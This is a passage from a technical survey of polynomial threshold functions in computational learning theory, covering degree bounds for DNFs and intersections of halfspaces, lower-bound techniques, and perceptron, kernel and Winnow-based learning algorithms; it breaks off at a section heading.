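We call a term long if it has at least t literals. If there are p long terms, they contain at least pt literals in total, so some variable occurs in at least pt/n of them, and with the same sign in at least half of those. We ask for the value of this variable. One of the two answers, which we call the good answer, makes at least a fraction t/(2n) of the long terms false, while the other may make none false. We repeat this until no long terms remain. The questions form a tree whose paths can be very long, but each path contains at most (2n/t) ln s + 1 good answers, because each good answer multiplies the number of long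 terms by at most 1 − t/(2n).

We can turn this tree into a list of rules using an idea of Avrim Blum's. We go through the leaves, visiting the good branch of each question before the bad branch, and for each leaf we write the rule "if all the good answers on the path to this leaf hold, use the DNF at this leaf". The first rule that applies to an input is always the one for the leaf that the input reaches. At each question on the input's path, a bad answer makes every rule in the good branch fail, and a good answer means that the input's rule comes before every rule in the bad branch.

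Let Cⱼ be the polynomial that equals 1 when the condition of rule j holds and 0 otherwise. Let Pⱼ be the Chebyshev polynomial for the DNF at that leaf, scaled so that its size is at least 1 on every input. Then the polynomial

A₁C₁P₁ + A₂C₂P₂ + A₃C₃P₃ + …

has the right sign, provided that each constant Aⱼ is larger than anything the later terms can add up to. Its degree is at most (2n/t) ln s + 1 + √t · ln(6s), rounded up. Choosing t = n^(2/3) makes both parts about n^(1/3) log s.

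With 1000 terms, the degree falls from 8700 to 2252 for a million variables but only from 276 to 226 for 1000 variables, so the better exponent matters mainly for large n. For any formula built from AND, OR and NOT, Servedio cites a theorem of Troy Lee that a formula with s leaves has threshold degree O(√s). The proof uses quantum algorithms that evaluate such formulas.

### Intersections of halfspaces

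We can get the right sign for the AND of two halfspaces by adding their weighted sums, with a small adjustment, if we first compress each one to a value near 1 or −1. Without the compression, the sign can be wrong. A polynomial needs high degree to do the compression when the sums vary widely in size, but a ratio of two polynomials can do it with very low degree. Donald Newman found this construction in 1964, and Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman applied it to the AND of two halfspaces in the 1990s.

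Suppose the weighted sum u always has size between 1 and N. Choose k points z₁, …, z_k between 1 and N whose logarithms are evenly spaced, zᵢ = N^((2i−1)/2k), and let q(u) = (u + z₁)(u + z₂)⋯(u + z_k). For positive u, each factor of q(−u) is smaller in size than the matching factor of q(u), and the factor whose zᵢ is closest to u is much smaller. So q(−u) is small compared with q(u), and the ratio

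S(u) = N^(−1/2k) · (q(u) − q(−u)) / (q(u) + q(−u))

is close to 1. When u changes sign, so does S(u). Sherstov (2009), in *The Intersection of Two Halfspaces Has High Threshold Degree*, gives a short proof that S(u) lies between N^(−1/k) and 1 for every u from 1 to N.

If 3ᵏ is larger than N, then S(u) always has absolute value above 1/3. Let u₁ and u₂ be the sums of the two halfspaces. When both are positive, S(u₁) + S(u₂) is above 2/3. When at least one is negative, S(u₁) + S(u₂) is below 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. So S(u₁) + S(u₂) − 2/3 is positive when both halfspaces are satisfied and negative otherwise. Multiplying this expression by the two denominators, which are positive, gives a polynomial of degree 2k with the same sign. For two majorities, each on its own 99 bits, N is 99 and k is 5, so the AND has threshold degree at most 10.

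For the AND of t halfspaces, each ratio must be accurate to about 1/t, and there are t denominators to clear. Adam Klivans, Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio showed that the degree is O(t log t · log W) if the absolute values of each halfspace's integer weights sum to at most W. They also used Chebyshev polynomials to get a bound of O(√W · log t), which is better when W is small and t is large.

The weights matter only because they limit how close a sum can come to zero, and a margin limits this directly. Klivans and Servedio (2006), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with a Margin*, scale the inputs to length 1 and assume that every input lies at distance at least ρ from each of the t boundaries. They measure this margin in the original space, not in the space of monomials. With weight vectors of length 1, each sum has absolute value between ρ and 1, which is the case N = 1/ρ. The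 intersection of two halfspaces with margin 0.01 has a PTF of degree 10, and with margin 0.0001 the degree is 18, in any dimension.

| Function of t halfspaces with margin ρ | Sufficient degree | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| AND | O(t log t · log(1/ρ)) | Newman's ratios |
| AND | O(√(1/ρ) · log t) | Chebyshev polynomials |
| Any Boolean function | O(t² log(1/ρ)) | Newman's ratios inside the function's Fourier expansion |

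The Chebyshev construction is better when there are many halfspaces and the margin ρ is wide. It uses the polynomial T_r(1 − w·x) with r about 1/√ρ. This polynomial stays between −1 and 1 when w·x is positive and is at least 2 when w·x is below −ρ. For t halfspaces, raising it to the power log₂(2t), rounded up, makes one violated halfspace outweigh all the others. The degree is 110 for 1000 halfspaces with margin 0.01. For two halfspaces with margin 0.0001 it is 200, compared with 18 for the ratio construction.

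Klivans and Servedio also bounded the coefficients, which earlier work had not done. For two halfspaces on n inputs stored to finite precision, the polynomial has degree K = O(log(1/ρ)). Its coefficient norm is M = (n/ρ)^O(log(1/ρ)) when it is scaled to have absolute value at least 1 on the data. The degree is close to optimal in ρ, since O'Donnell and Servedio had already shown that some data in the plane requires degree of order log(1/ρ)/log log(1/ρ). According to *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces* (2025), learning through this representation is still the best known method for arbitrary distributions.

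### Averaging over symmetries

Minsky and Papert proved their lower bounds by reducing a polynomial in many variables to a polynomial in one. Suppose the sign of a degree-d polynomial p gives the parity of n bits, each 0 or 1. Reordering the bits does not change their parity, so the average of p over all reorderings also has the right sign. On inputs with m ones, the average of a product of j distinct variables is C(m,j)/C(n,j), which is a polynomial of degree j in m. The average of p is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most d. Its sign alternates at m = 0, 1, 2, …, n, so it has at least n roots, and d is at least n.

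They also used this method on a DNF with m terms, each an AND of 4m² variables that occur in no other term, for a total of n = 4m³ variables. Reordering the variables inside a term doesn't change the function. Averaging over these reorderings turns p into a polynomial r(a₁, …, a_m) of degree at most d, where aᵢ is the number of ones in term i. The DNF is true exactly when some aᵢ equals 4m². To get down to one variable, substitute

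aᵢ = 4m² − (2i − 1 − v)²

for every i. At v = 1, 3, 5, …, 2m − 1, one of the counts equals 4m² and the DNF is true. At v = 0, 2, 4, …, 2m, every count is lower and the DNF is false. The resulting polynomial in v changes sign 2m times. Its degree is at most 2d, because the substitution is quadratic, so d is at least m, which is (n/4)^(1/3).

The bound is exact for this function. Let uᵢ = 4m² − aᵢ be the number of zeros in term i. The product u₁u₂⋯u_m is 0 when some term is true and at least 1 otherwise, so ½ − u₁u₂⋯u_m has the right sign and degree m. For general DNFs, the lower bound of order n^(1/3) shows that Klivans and Servedio's upper bound on degree is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the number of terms is polynomial in n. Circuits with more alternating layers of AND and OR can need higher degree. Servedio reports a theorem of Alexander Sherstov and Pei Wu that circuits of constant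 depth k and polynomial size can need degree n^((k−1)/(k+1)), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is 1/3 at depth 2 and 1/2 at depth 3, and it approaches 1 as the depth grows.

### Duality

Averaging works only for functions with many symmetries, such as parity. The following criterion covers every function f on a finite set of inputs:

f has threshold degree above d exactly when some probability distribution μ on the inputs gives f(x)p(x) an average of zero for every polynomial p of degree at most d.

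Under such a distribution, no polynomial of degree at most d is correlated with the label. One direction of the proof is easy. If a polynomial p of degree at most d had the right sign everywhere, f(x)p(x) would be positive on every input, so its average under any μ would be positive rather than zero.

The other half of the argument is geometric. Let φ(x) be the vector of all monomials of degree at most d, and let v_x = f(x)φ(x) for every input x. A polynomial with coefficient vector a has the same sign as f on every input exactly when a·v_x > 0 for all x. Let H be the set of all weighted averages of the vectors v_x.

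1. Suppose H does not contain the origin, and let a be the point of H closest to it. Then a·v is at least |a|² for every v in H, because otherwise a short step from a towards v would lead to a point of H that is even closer to the origin. So a·v_x > 0 for all x, and a gives a PTF of degree at most d.
2. Suppose H contains the origin. Then there are weights μ(x), none negative and with sum 1, for which Σ μ(x)f(x)φ(x) = 0. Each coordinate of this equation is the statement that f has zero correlation with one monomial under μ, and every polynomial of degree at most d is a sum of such monomials.

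Sherstov derives the criterion from a theorem that Paul Gordan proved in the nineteenth century. The proof does not require the list of monomials to be complete, so the criterion also holds for any set of monomials. *Exponential Quantum-Classical Gaps in Multiparty Nondeterministic Communication Complexity* (2013) uses this more general form, which comes from O'Donnell and Servedio.

For parity, the uniform distribution meets the condition, because different monomials are uncorrelated over the cube. Such distributions also give bounds for composed functions. Suppose f has threshold degree D, and μ is a distribution under which f is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below D. Then the XOR of k copies of f on separate inputs has threshold degree at least kD. This is because a monomial of degree below kD has degree below D in at least one copy, and when each input is drawn independently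 from μ, the factor from that copy averages to zero. Sherstov extended this to any outer function F, showing that composing F with copies of f gives threshold degree at least the product of the threshold degrees of F and f.

To rule out a PTF of degree d, the correlations must be exactly zero. *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials* points out that a function can have exponentially small correlation with every feature and still be the sign of a weighted sum of those features. The geometric proof shows that the smallest coefficient norm that f allows at degree d is 1/δ, where δ is the distance from the origin to H. So if some distribution makes all the correlations tiny but not zero, a PTF of degree d may still exist, but its coefficients must be huge.

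### Two halfspaces without a margin

Sherstov used duality to prove that the AND of two halfspaces can need degree proportional to n. O'Donnell and Servedio had proved the first explicit lower bound, of order log n/log log n, and Sherstov had raised it to √n in 2009, shortly before proving the linear bound.

Sherstov's proof first shows that Newman's approach is close to optimal. Suppose f and g are functions on separate inputs, neither of them always false, and their AND has threshold degree d. The polynomial for the AND may mix the two inputs, but he proved that some ratios of polynomials of degree at most 4d still approximate f and g separately, with errors that add up to less than 1. It is therefore enough to find a halfspace that no low-degree ratio approximates well.

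In one variable, the limits of such ratios were already clear. Approximating the sign of s for all whole numbers s from −2ᵏ to 2ᵏ except 0, with error below ½, takes degree of order k. A halfspace on n bits whose sum takes exponentially many values looks just as hard, but a polynomial in the separate bits has more freedom than a polynomial in their sum. With weights that are powers of 2, for instance, a few bits can reveal most of what there is to know about the sum. *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials* prevents this by choosing the weights at random. The halfspace has 2n bits and computes

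sign(½ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − 2^(k+1) · (xₙ₊₁ + … + x₂ₙ)),

where k is a small constant fraction of n and each wᵢ is a random whole number from 0 to 2^(k+1) − 1. The proof then has three steps.

1. For each remainder s, collect the settings of the first n bits for which w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ leaves remainder s on division by 2^(k+1). For nearly every choice of weights, each of these sets carries a distribution μ_s under which every polynomial of degree up to k has the same average for all s. So a polynomial of low degree cannot detect the remainder.
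2. Take any ratio of polynomials that approximates the halfspace. Draw the first n bits from μ_s and switch on as many of the last n bits as it takes to bring the total to exactly s + ½. The sign of the halfspace is then the sign of s.
3. Average the numerator and the denominator over μ_s. By step 1, the two averages are polynomials in s alone, and their degrees have not increased. Their ratio approximates the sign of s for all s up to 2ᵏ in size, so its degree must be of order k, which is proportional to n.

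Random weights fail with probability at most e^(−n/3). The proof establishes the growth rate but does not compute the constant fraction, so it gives no figure for, say, 100 inputs.

| Function | Sufficient degree | Degree that some cases need |
|---|---|---|
| DNF with polynomially many terms | O(n^(1/3) log n) | order n^(1/3) |
| Formula with s leaves | O(√s) | order √s |
| AND of two majorities | O(log n) | order log n |
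| AND of a halfspace and a majority | O(√n · log n) | order √(n log n) |
| AND of two halfspaces | n | order n |

The last row covers sign networks with three neurons. By the counting bounds, the class of these networks has VC dimension at most of order n log n, but some of them have no PTF of degree below a constant fraction of n, so the feature expansion has exponentially many coordinates. Dropping unneeded monomials doesn't solve this, because *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials* also proves that some ANDs of two halfspaces need exponentially many monomials of any degree. Low-degree PTFs therefore cannot represent every small sign network, and a learning guarantee based on low-degree PTFs needs a further assumption about the network or the data.

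A margin of ρ is enough to give the AND of two sign units a PTF of degree O(log(1/ρ)). Sherstov's examples are consistent with this bound. Their weights grow exponentially with n, so inputs can come exponentially close to a boundary, and the bound is then proportional to n. Weights of limited precision exclude such cases. Suppose two sign units read the same 1000 inputs, each 1 or −1, with whole-number weights between −127 and 127 and a bias of ½. Each sum has absolute value between ½ and 127,000.5, so N is 254,001, k = 12 is enough, and the AND has a PTF of degree 24. But a degree-24 PTF on 1000 inputs has about 10⁴⁸ possible monomials, far too many to learn it by listing its features.

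### Degree against coefficient size

Raising the degree can make the coefficients much smaller. The standard example is ODD-MAX-BIT, which is true when the last 1 in a string of n bits is at an odd position. This function is a halfspace with exponentially large weights. Position i has weight 2ⁱ, positive for odd i and negative for even i, so the last 1 outweighs all the earlier 1s combined. Beigel proved in the 1990s that any degree-d polynomial with integer coefficients whose sign matches the function has total weight at least 2^(cn/d²), for some positive constant c.

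*Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* (2022) gives a proof by repeated doubling. It divides the positions into blocks of length about a suitable constant times d². With all bits off, p has size at least 1 because it is a nonzero integer. Suppose some input with bits on only in the first i blocks gives p a size of at least 2ⁱ. In the next block, the proof uses only bits whose position has the parity that flips the answer, so switching on any of them changes the sign of p. If p stayed below 2^(i+1) in size for every choice of these bits, then p, shifted and rescaled, would approximate their OR to within 1/3. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy had shown that approximating the OR of b bits this closely takes degree of order √b, which exceeds d for blocks of this length. So some choice of bits gives p a size of at least 2^(i+1). After n/d² blocks, up to a constant factor, p has reached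 size 2^(cn/d²) for some constant c > 0.

The proof uses integer coefficients only to ensure that p has size at least 1 at the start, so it also applies to a (K,M)-PTF on the cube. There p(x) is at most M√N, the length of the coefficient vector times the length of the feature vector. So M√N is at least 2^(cn/K²), and the margin of ODD-MAX-BIT at degree K is at most 2^(−cn/K²). Going from degree 1 to degree 10 divides the exponent in this bound by 100.

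This trade-off is tight for degrees up to about n^(1/3). *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes degree-d polynomials for ODD-MAX-BIT with weight 2^(n/d²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For higher degrees, Servedio, Li-Yang Tan and Justin Thaler proved a stronger lower bound, which *Hardness Amplification and the Approximate Degree of Constant-Depth Circuits* quotes as exp(c√(n/d)). The two lower bounds cross at d = n^(1/3).

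ODD-MAX-BIT also has a DNF with polynomially many terms, so some DNFs need weight about 2^(n^(1/3)) at degree n^(1/3). Klivans and Servedio's construction can give much larger weight, because its constants Aⱼ can grow with every rule and the list may have exponentially many rules. They asked whether every polynomial-size DNF has a polynomial threshold function of degree about n^(1/3) and weight about 2^(n^(1/3)).

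The plain Chebyshev construction keeps the coefficient norm small. On the cube, a polynomial's coefficient norm equals the root-mean-square of its values, so it is at most the largest absolute value. For a DNF with s terms, the sum of the Chebyshev polynomials minus ½ has absolute value between 1/6 and s on every input. Multiplying it by 6 gives a (K,M)-PTF with K = √t · ln(6s), rounded up, and M at most 6s.

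The Minsky–Papert DNF with ten terms of 400 variables each shows that a small coefficient norm does not guarantee a wide margin. The polynomial ½ − u₁u₂⋯u₁₀ has degree 10, but its values reach 400¹⁰ in magnitude, and its coefficient norm after scaling is about 2 × 10²³. The Chebyshev construction has degree 82 and a norm of at most 60. The degree-10 polynomial still has the wider margin, about 10⁻³⁸. A margin over N monomials is at most 1/√N, and degree 82 allows about 10¹⁷² monomials, so every margin at that degree is below 10⁻⁸⁶.

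## Learning algorithms with guarantees for any distribution

If we can prove that every function in a class has threshold degree at most d, we can learn the class under any input distribution with a three-step algorithm.

1. Draw m labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and replace each input xᵢ by φ(xᵢ), the list of its N monomial values.
2. Find a coefficient vector a with yᵢ a·φ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.
3. Output the PTF sign(a·φ(x)).

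The second step is a linear program, which here means finding N numbers that satisfy m linear inequalities. A solution exists because the target's own polynomial has the right sign on all m examples, and multiplying it by a large enough constant makes every value at least 1 in absolute value. Known algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in m, N and the number of digits in the data. Since N is at most (en/d)^d on the cube, the procedure takes time n^O(d) for a fixed accuracy. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved this theorem in 1989.

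A PTF that fits enough random examples probably also predicts well on new ones, and Goldberg and colleagues give a short proof. A PTF whose error exceeds ε agrees with a random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability below e^(−εm). There are at most 2^(nN) PTFs of degree d on the cube, where N is the number of monomials of degree at most d, so the chance that any PTF with error above ε fits all the examples is at most 2^(nN)e^(−εm). For 100 bits, degree 2 and ε = δ = 0.01, about 35 million examples are enough to bring this chance below δ.

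A sharper argument also covers real inputs. Suppose the learner chooses the shortest vector a among all solutions of step 2, as a support vector machine does. This vector is a weighted sum of at most N of the vectors yᵢφ(xᵢ), and deleting any other example leaves it unchanged. If we draw m + 1 examples, set one aside at random and train on the rest, the learner can get that example wrong only if it is one of the at most N examples in the sum for the full set. Its average error is therefore at most N/(m + 1). For 100 bits and degree 2, this bound is 1% after about 505,000 examples.

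Neither argument assumes anything about the input distribution. The feature expansion requires this because the monomials of a random input are strongly dependent on one another, and the monomials of a normally distributed input are not normally distributed. A halfspace learner that works only for normally distributed inputs would therefore not work in step 2.

### What the learner yields

Each upper bound on threshold degree now becomes a running time. The table combines the theorem with degree bounds that Servedio collects.

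| Class on n bits | Threshold degree at most | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| ANDs of ORs of k literals (k-CNF) | k | n^O(k) |
| DNF with k terms | k | n^O(k) |
| Decision tree with s leaves | log₂ s | n^O(log s) |
| DNF with s terms | O(n^(1/3) log s) | 2^(n^(1/3) log s), up to log factors in the exponent |
| Formula with s leaves | O(√s) | n^O(√s) |
| AND of t halfspaces of weight W | O(min(t log t log W, √W log t)) | n to that power |

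For the first three classes, other algorithms match the running times in the table. For k-CNF, no algorithm can be much faster, because learning the class takes about n^k examples. Nobody has found a similar limit for DNFs with k terms, but n^O(k) has been the best known running time for constant k since Valiant's 1984 paper. For DNFs with many terms and for general formulas, Servedio knows of no other method that reaches the times in the table.

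*Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) gives a faster method for learning ANDs of many halfspaces that does not use polynomials. It learns an AND of t halfspaces with margin ρ in time 2^O(√(n log(1/ρ) log t)), times a polynomial in t, 1/ρ and 1/ε. The algorithm draws a large set of positive examples and a small set of q negative ones, and picks a random halfspace among those that classify both sets correctly. Some target halfspace w₁ rejects at least a fraction 1/t of the negative inputs, so it rejects all q of them with probability at least t^(−q). When it does, every weight vector within distance ρ of w₁ also classifies both sets correctly, and these vectors fill roughly a fraction ρⁿ of the space. Useless halfspaces, which reject almost nothing, fill less than that if there are about (1/ρ)^(n/q) positive examples. Increasing q requires more retries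 but fewer examples, and balancing the two gives the square root in the exponent. Boosting, a standard way of combining weak predictors, then produces an accurate one.

With n halfspaces of weight n², the degree bound in the table exceeds n, so it is useless, while this method takes time 2^√n up to log factors in the exponent. With only two such halfspaces, the polynomial method is much faster, taking time n^O(log n).

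The polynomial method learns an intersection of two halfspaces with margin γ in time n^O(log(1/γ)). Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions*, note that evaluating the learned hypothesis on even a single input can take superpolynomial time. They get a polynomial-time algorithm by also assuming that the part of the input in the plane spanned by the two weight vectors is independent of the rest. The algorithm finds a direction close to that plane and cuts the space into thin slabs across it. Within a slab, the label depends on essentially one remaining coordinate and the positive inputs form an interval, which a degree-2 PTF can describe. It is not known whether a margin alone is enough for polynomial time.

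### The perceptron and its kernel

The linear program has to handle all N coefficients, but the perceptron can avoid writing them down, and its guarantee depends on the margin. It starts with a = 0, takes the examples one at a time and predicts sign(a·φ(x)), adding yφ(x) to a only after a mistake. Suppose the target is a (K,M)-PTF with coefficient vector u, so that |u| ≤ M and y u·φ(x) ≥ 1 on every example. Two facts limit the number of mistakes, q.

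- Each mistake increases a·u by y u·φ(x), which is at least 1. After q mistakes, a·u is at least q.
- Each mistake increases |a|² by 2y a·φ(x) + |φ(x)|². The first term is at most zero because the prediction was wrong, and the second is at most N. After q mistakes, |a|² is at most qN.

Since a·u ≤ |a||u|, it follows that q ≤ M√(qN), and so

q ≤ M²N.

This mistake bound is the squared product of the feature vector's length and the coefficient vector's norm. It is a special case of the perceptron convergence theorem, which *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms* (Khardon, Roth and Servedio, 2011) states for any bounded inputs. The bound holds for every sequence of examples, whatever its length or order.

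For n = 100, K = 2 and M = 1, which covers every function of two unknown bits, the perceptron makes at most 5051 mistakes. If K rises to 10, the number of features and the mistake bound are both about 2 × 10¹³.

A mistake bound gives a sample bound. Run the perceptron once through m random examples and output the coefficient vector it held at a randomly chosen moment. The average error of that vector is the expected number of mistakes divided by m, which is at most M²N/m. A different bound covers every polynomial that fits the sample with the full margin 1/(M√N), however the learner found it. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved that with probability 1 − δ all such polynomials have error at most

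c · (M²N ln(em/(M²N)) + ln(e/δ)) / m,

where c is a constant they do not specify. In 1999 Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor had a factor of ln² m in place of the first logarithm. Allan Grønlund and colleagues constructed distributions in 2020 on which some large-margin halfspace really does have an error of this order, so the remaining logarithm is necessary for a statement about all of them. Their construction uses general points in a ball, and the monomial vectors of bit strings might behave better.

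The perceptron can also run without listing the features. Its vector a is always a sum of terms yᵢφ(xᵢ) over past mistakes, so a prediction needs only the products φ(xᵢ)·φ(x). The function that returns such a product directly from the two inputs is a kernel. At degree 2 on the cube, with c = x·z, it is

φ(x)·φ(z) = 1 + c + (c² − n)/2.

One inner product of two 100-bit strings thus replaces 5051 multiplications. For higher K, if x and z agree in s positions, the kernel is the sum of the first K + 1 coefficients of (1 + t)^s(1 − t)^(n−s), which is quick to compute even at K = 10. The more common polynomial kernel (1 + x·z)^K uses the same monomials but weights them unequally. For the target x₁x₂ on 100 bits with K = 2, this changes the mistake bound from 5051 to 5100.

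A kernel reduces computation but not the number of examples needed. After m examples, the predictor of any kernel method is a weighted sum of m functions, one per example, so it lies in a subspace of at most m dimensions within the N-dimensional space of polynomials. Under uniformly random bits, the N monomials are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, so the squared lengths of their projections onto this subspace add up to at most m. If the target is one of these monomials, the method can therefore capture at most a fraction m/N of its mean square, averaged over the N possible targets. With 100 bits and K = 10, a billion examples capture at most about 0.005% on average. This bound applies to the mean-square fit and does not directly limit the number of wrong signs.

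Almost all of those monomials are parities of 10 bits, and for parities this requirement comes from the method. A parity is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination finds one that fits the data in polynomial time. There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities on 100 bits, so by the bound for finite classes, about 7400 examples are enough at ε = δ = 0.01 under any distribution.

Adding features can also hurt. Khardon and colleagues studied the perceptron with a kernel whose features are all 2ⁿ ANDs of unnegated variables, when the target is the AND of all n variables. An ordinary perceptron on the n bits makes only polynomially many mistakes on this target. With the kernel, the first two examples, all zeros and all ones, leave almost every feature with weight 1. An input with n/20 ones then activates 2^(n/20) features, and the perceptron mislabels it. Correcting this mistake barely changes the prediction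 on the next such input, because the inputs share at most n/80 ones, so the perceptron makes at least e^(n/9600) mistakes. This bound grows exponentially but slowly, reaching a million only at about 133,000 variables.

### What the margin buys and what the degree costs

On the full cube, a (K,M)-PTF has M ≥ 1, so M²N is at least N and the margin gives no improvement over the bound N/(m + 1), which holds however small the margin is. A margin does reduce the number of examples needed when the data contain no inputs near the boundary. For example, suppose the inputs have 100 bits, the averages of the first 50 and the last 50 bits both have absolute value at least ½, and the label is the XOR of the two majorities. Four times the product of the two averages is a degree-2 polynomial with absolute value at least 1 on this data. Its weight is spread evenly over 2500 monomials, so its coefficient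 norm is only 0.08, and the perceptron makes at most 32 mistakes. With a million bits there are 5 × 10¹¹ features, but the norm falls to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and the bound is still 32. The learner is also fast, because the kernel needs only one inner product for each stored mistake.

Raising the degree by one multiplies N by roughly n/K, and the mistake bound grows by the same factor unless M falls to compensate. In the majority example, M falls as n grows because many monomials contribute. If the target is a single unknown monomial on the full cube, M stays at 1 and the bound grows by the full factor of roughly n/K.

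A class can be learnable from few examples but take a long time to learn if it contains few functions and those functions need PTFs of high degree. There are at most 3^(ns) DNFs with s terms on n bits, so for ten terms on 1000 bits and ε = δ = 0.01, about 1.1 million examples are enough. The fastest known algorithm for s-term DNFs in general still takes time exponential in about n^(1/3) log s. The PTF learner also uses far more examples than the class requires, because it searches among all PTFs of the right degree.

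### Sparse polynomials

A PTF is sparse if its polynomial has few nonzero coefficients. Sparsity greatly reduces the number of examples a learner needs. If a polynomial on n bits uses s of N possible monomials, there are at most N^s ways to choose the monomials and at most 2^(ns) functions for each choice. By these bounds, about 100,000 examples are enough to learn a PTF with ten monomials of degree up to 10 on 100 bits, for ε = δ = 0.01. However, the learner has to find the right ten among 2 × 10¹³ possible monomials.

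Nick Littlestone's 1988 Winnow algorithm comes close to this number when the coefficients are small integers. After a mistake, it multiplies or divides the weights of the active features by a constant, whereas the perceptron adds to or subtracts from them. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* runs Winnow on the expanded features. If the target has degree d and its integer coefficients have absolute values summing to W, the algorithm makes O(W² d log n) mistakes and takes time n^O(d) per example. For a function of k unknown bits, W depends only on k, so for fixed k the mistake bound grows like log n, while the perceptron's grows like n^k.

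In exchange, the algorithm takes longer to run, and no kernel is likely to remove the extra time. Khardon and colleagues proved that simulating Winnow efficiently over all ANDs of unnegated variables would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in #P, the class of counting problems that includes counting the solutions of a logical formula.

Researchers have studied the exchange between examples and time most closely for decision lists, which are chains of "if this literal holds, output this bit, otherwise continue". An algorithm is attribute-efficient if it runs in polynomial time and the number of examples grows polynomially with the length of the target's description, instead of with n. Avrim Blum asked in 1990 whether such an algorithm exists for decision lists of length k. The known methods each give up something:

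| Method | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald Rivest's greedy algorithm | O(kn) | O(kn²) |
| Majority vote over all lists that fit | O(k log n) | n^O(k) |
| Winnow on the original bits | 2^O(k) log n | 2^O(k) n log n |
| Winnow on monomials of degree about k^(1/3) | about 2^(k^(1/3)) log n | about n^(k^(1/3)) |

*Attribute-Efficient Learning and Weight-Degree Tradeoffs for Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Servedio, Tan and Thaler, 2012) extends the last row to degrees d above k^(1/3). Its algorithm runs Winnow on ANDs that may contain negated variables, which a polynomial in the original bits can express only with larger coefficients. It needs about 2^√(k/d) · log n examples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent and a polynomial factor in k and d. At degree √k, the exponent falls from k^(1/3) to k^(1/4).

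*Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* gives a polynomial-time method for learning parities of k of n bits from O(n^(1−1/k)) examples. With a million bits and k = 3, that is on the order of 10,000 examples, compared with on the order of a million for plain Gaussian elimination.

*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions with Nasty Noise* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) shows that similarly few examples are enough to learn PTFs of any fixed degree that depend on few variables, but only for normally distributed inputs. Without such an assumption, sparsity probably does not make learning fast, since *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) gives evidence that even PTFs with both low degree and few monomials are hard to learn.

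### Choosing which labels to ask for

An active learner sees unlabelled inputs and decides which labels to request. For a threshold on the line, binary search finds the boundary among a million points with about 20 labels. This advantage disappears at degree 2, because a quadratic can be positive at any single point of the million and negative at all the others. A learner that has seen only negative labels therefore still has to check nearly every point.

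Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions*, restored the advantage in one variable by letting the learner also ask for the signs of the polynomial's derivatives. For a medical measurement, asking for the sign of the first derivative is like asking a doctor whether the patient is getting better or worse. At degree 2, the derivative is linear, so one binary search finds where it changes sign. The polynomial is monotone on each side of that point, so one more search on each side finds where the polynomial itself changes sign. The three searches take about 60 questions. For degree d and m points, the same idea, starting from the highest derivative, needs O(d³ log m) questions, and every method needs at least order d log m. If even one of the derivatives is unavailable, the number of questions is again proportional to m. In two variables, the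 method fails already at degree 2, even if the learner can ask for the signs of all first and second derivatives.

Learners are more powerful when they can choose inputs and ask for their labels. Servedio describes how to use such queries to find the k relevant bits of a junta. The learner takes two inputs with different labels, flips half of the bits where they differ in one of them, and asks for the new label. Repeating this finds a relevant bit with about log₂ n queries. Learning the whole junta takes time polynomial in n and 2^k, compared with about n^k from random examples alone.

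### Wrong labels

If some labels are wrong, the linear program may have no solution, and the remedy depends on how the errors arise. Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala showed in 1996 that if every label flips independently with the same probability η < ½, halfspaces are still learnable in polynomial time, to any accuracy and under any distribution. The feature expansion extends their result to degree-d PTFs, with running time n^O(d).

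In Massart noise, the probability that a label is flipped can vary by input, up to a maximum of η. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces under any distribution with this noise, with error at most η + ε. This can be far from the best possible error. If η is 0.3 but only 1% of labels flip on average, the true halfspace has 1% error, while the guarantee allows about 30%. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) and *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) give evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better.

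In the agnostic setting, where errors are arbitrary, *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2024) describes efficient learning as likely infeasible without assumptions on the distribution, even for very simple classes. The obstacle is again computation time, not the number of examples. Larsen and Schalburg's theorem also covers polynomials that miss the margin on a fraction L of the sample. Their error exceeds L by a term of order √(L ln(e/L) M²N/m), plus smaller terms, and this excess vanishes as m grows. But finding the polynomial with the smallest L is a hard search problem. A soft-margin support vector machine instead solves an easy convex problem, minimising a combination of the vector's length and the total amount by which examples fall short of the margin. However, a few wrong labels far from the boundary can then outweigh many correct ones near it.

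## Replacing a network's activations by polynomials

Over a bounded range, a polynomial can closely approximate a sigmoid or ReLU activation. Replacing every activation in a network with such a polynomial makes the whole network a polynomial in its inputs, which a kernel method can learn under any input distribution. The data and running time required depend on the degree of the network's polynomial and the size of its coefficients.

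### One unit

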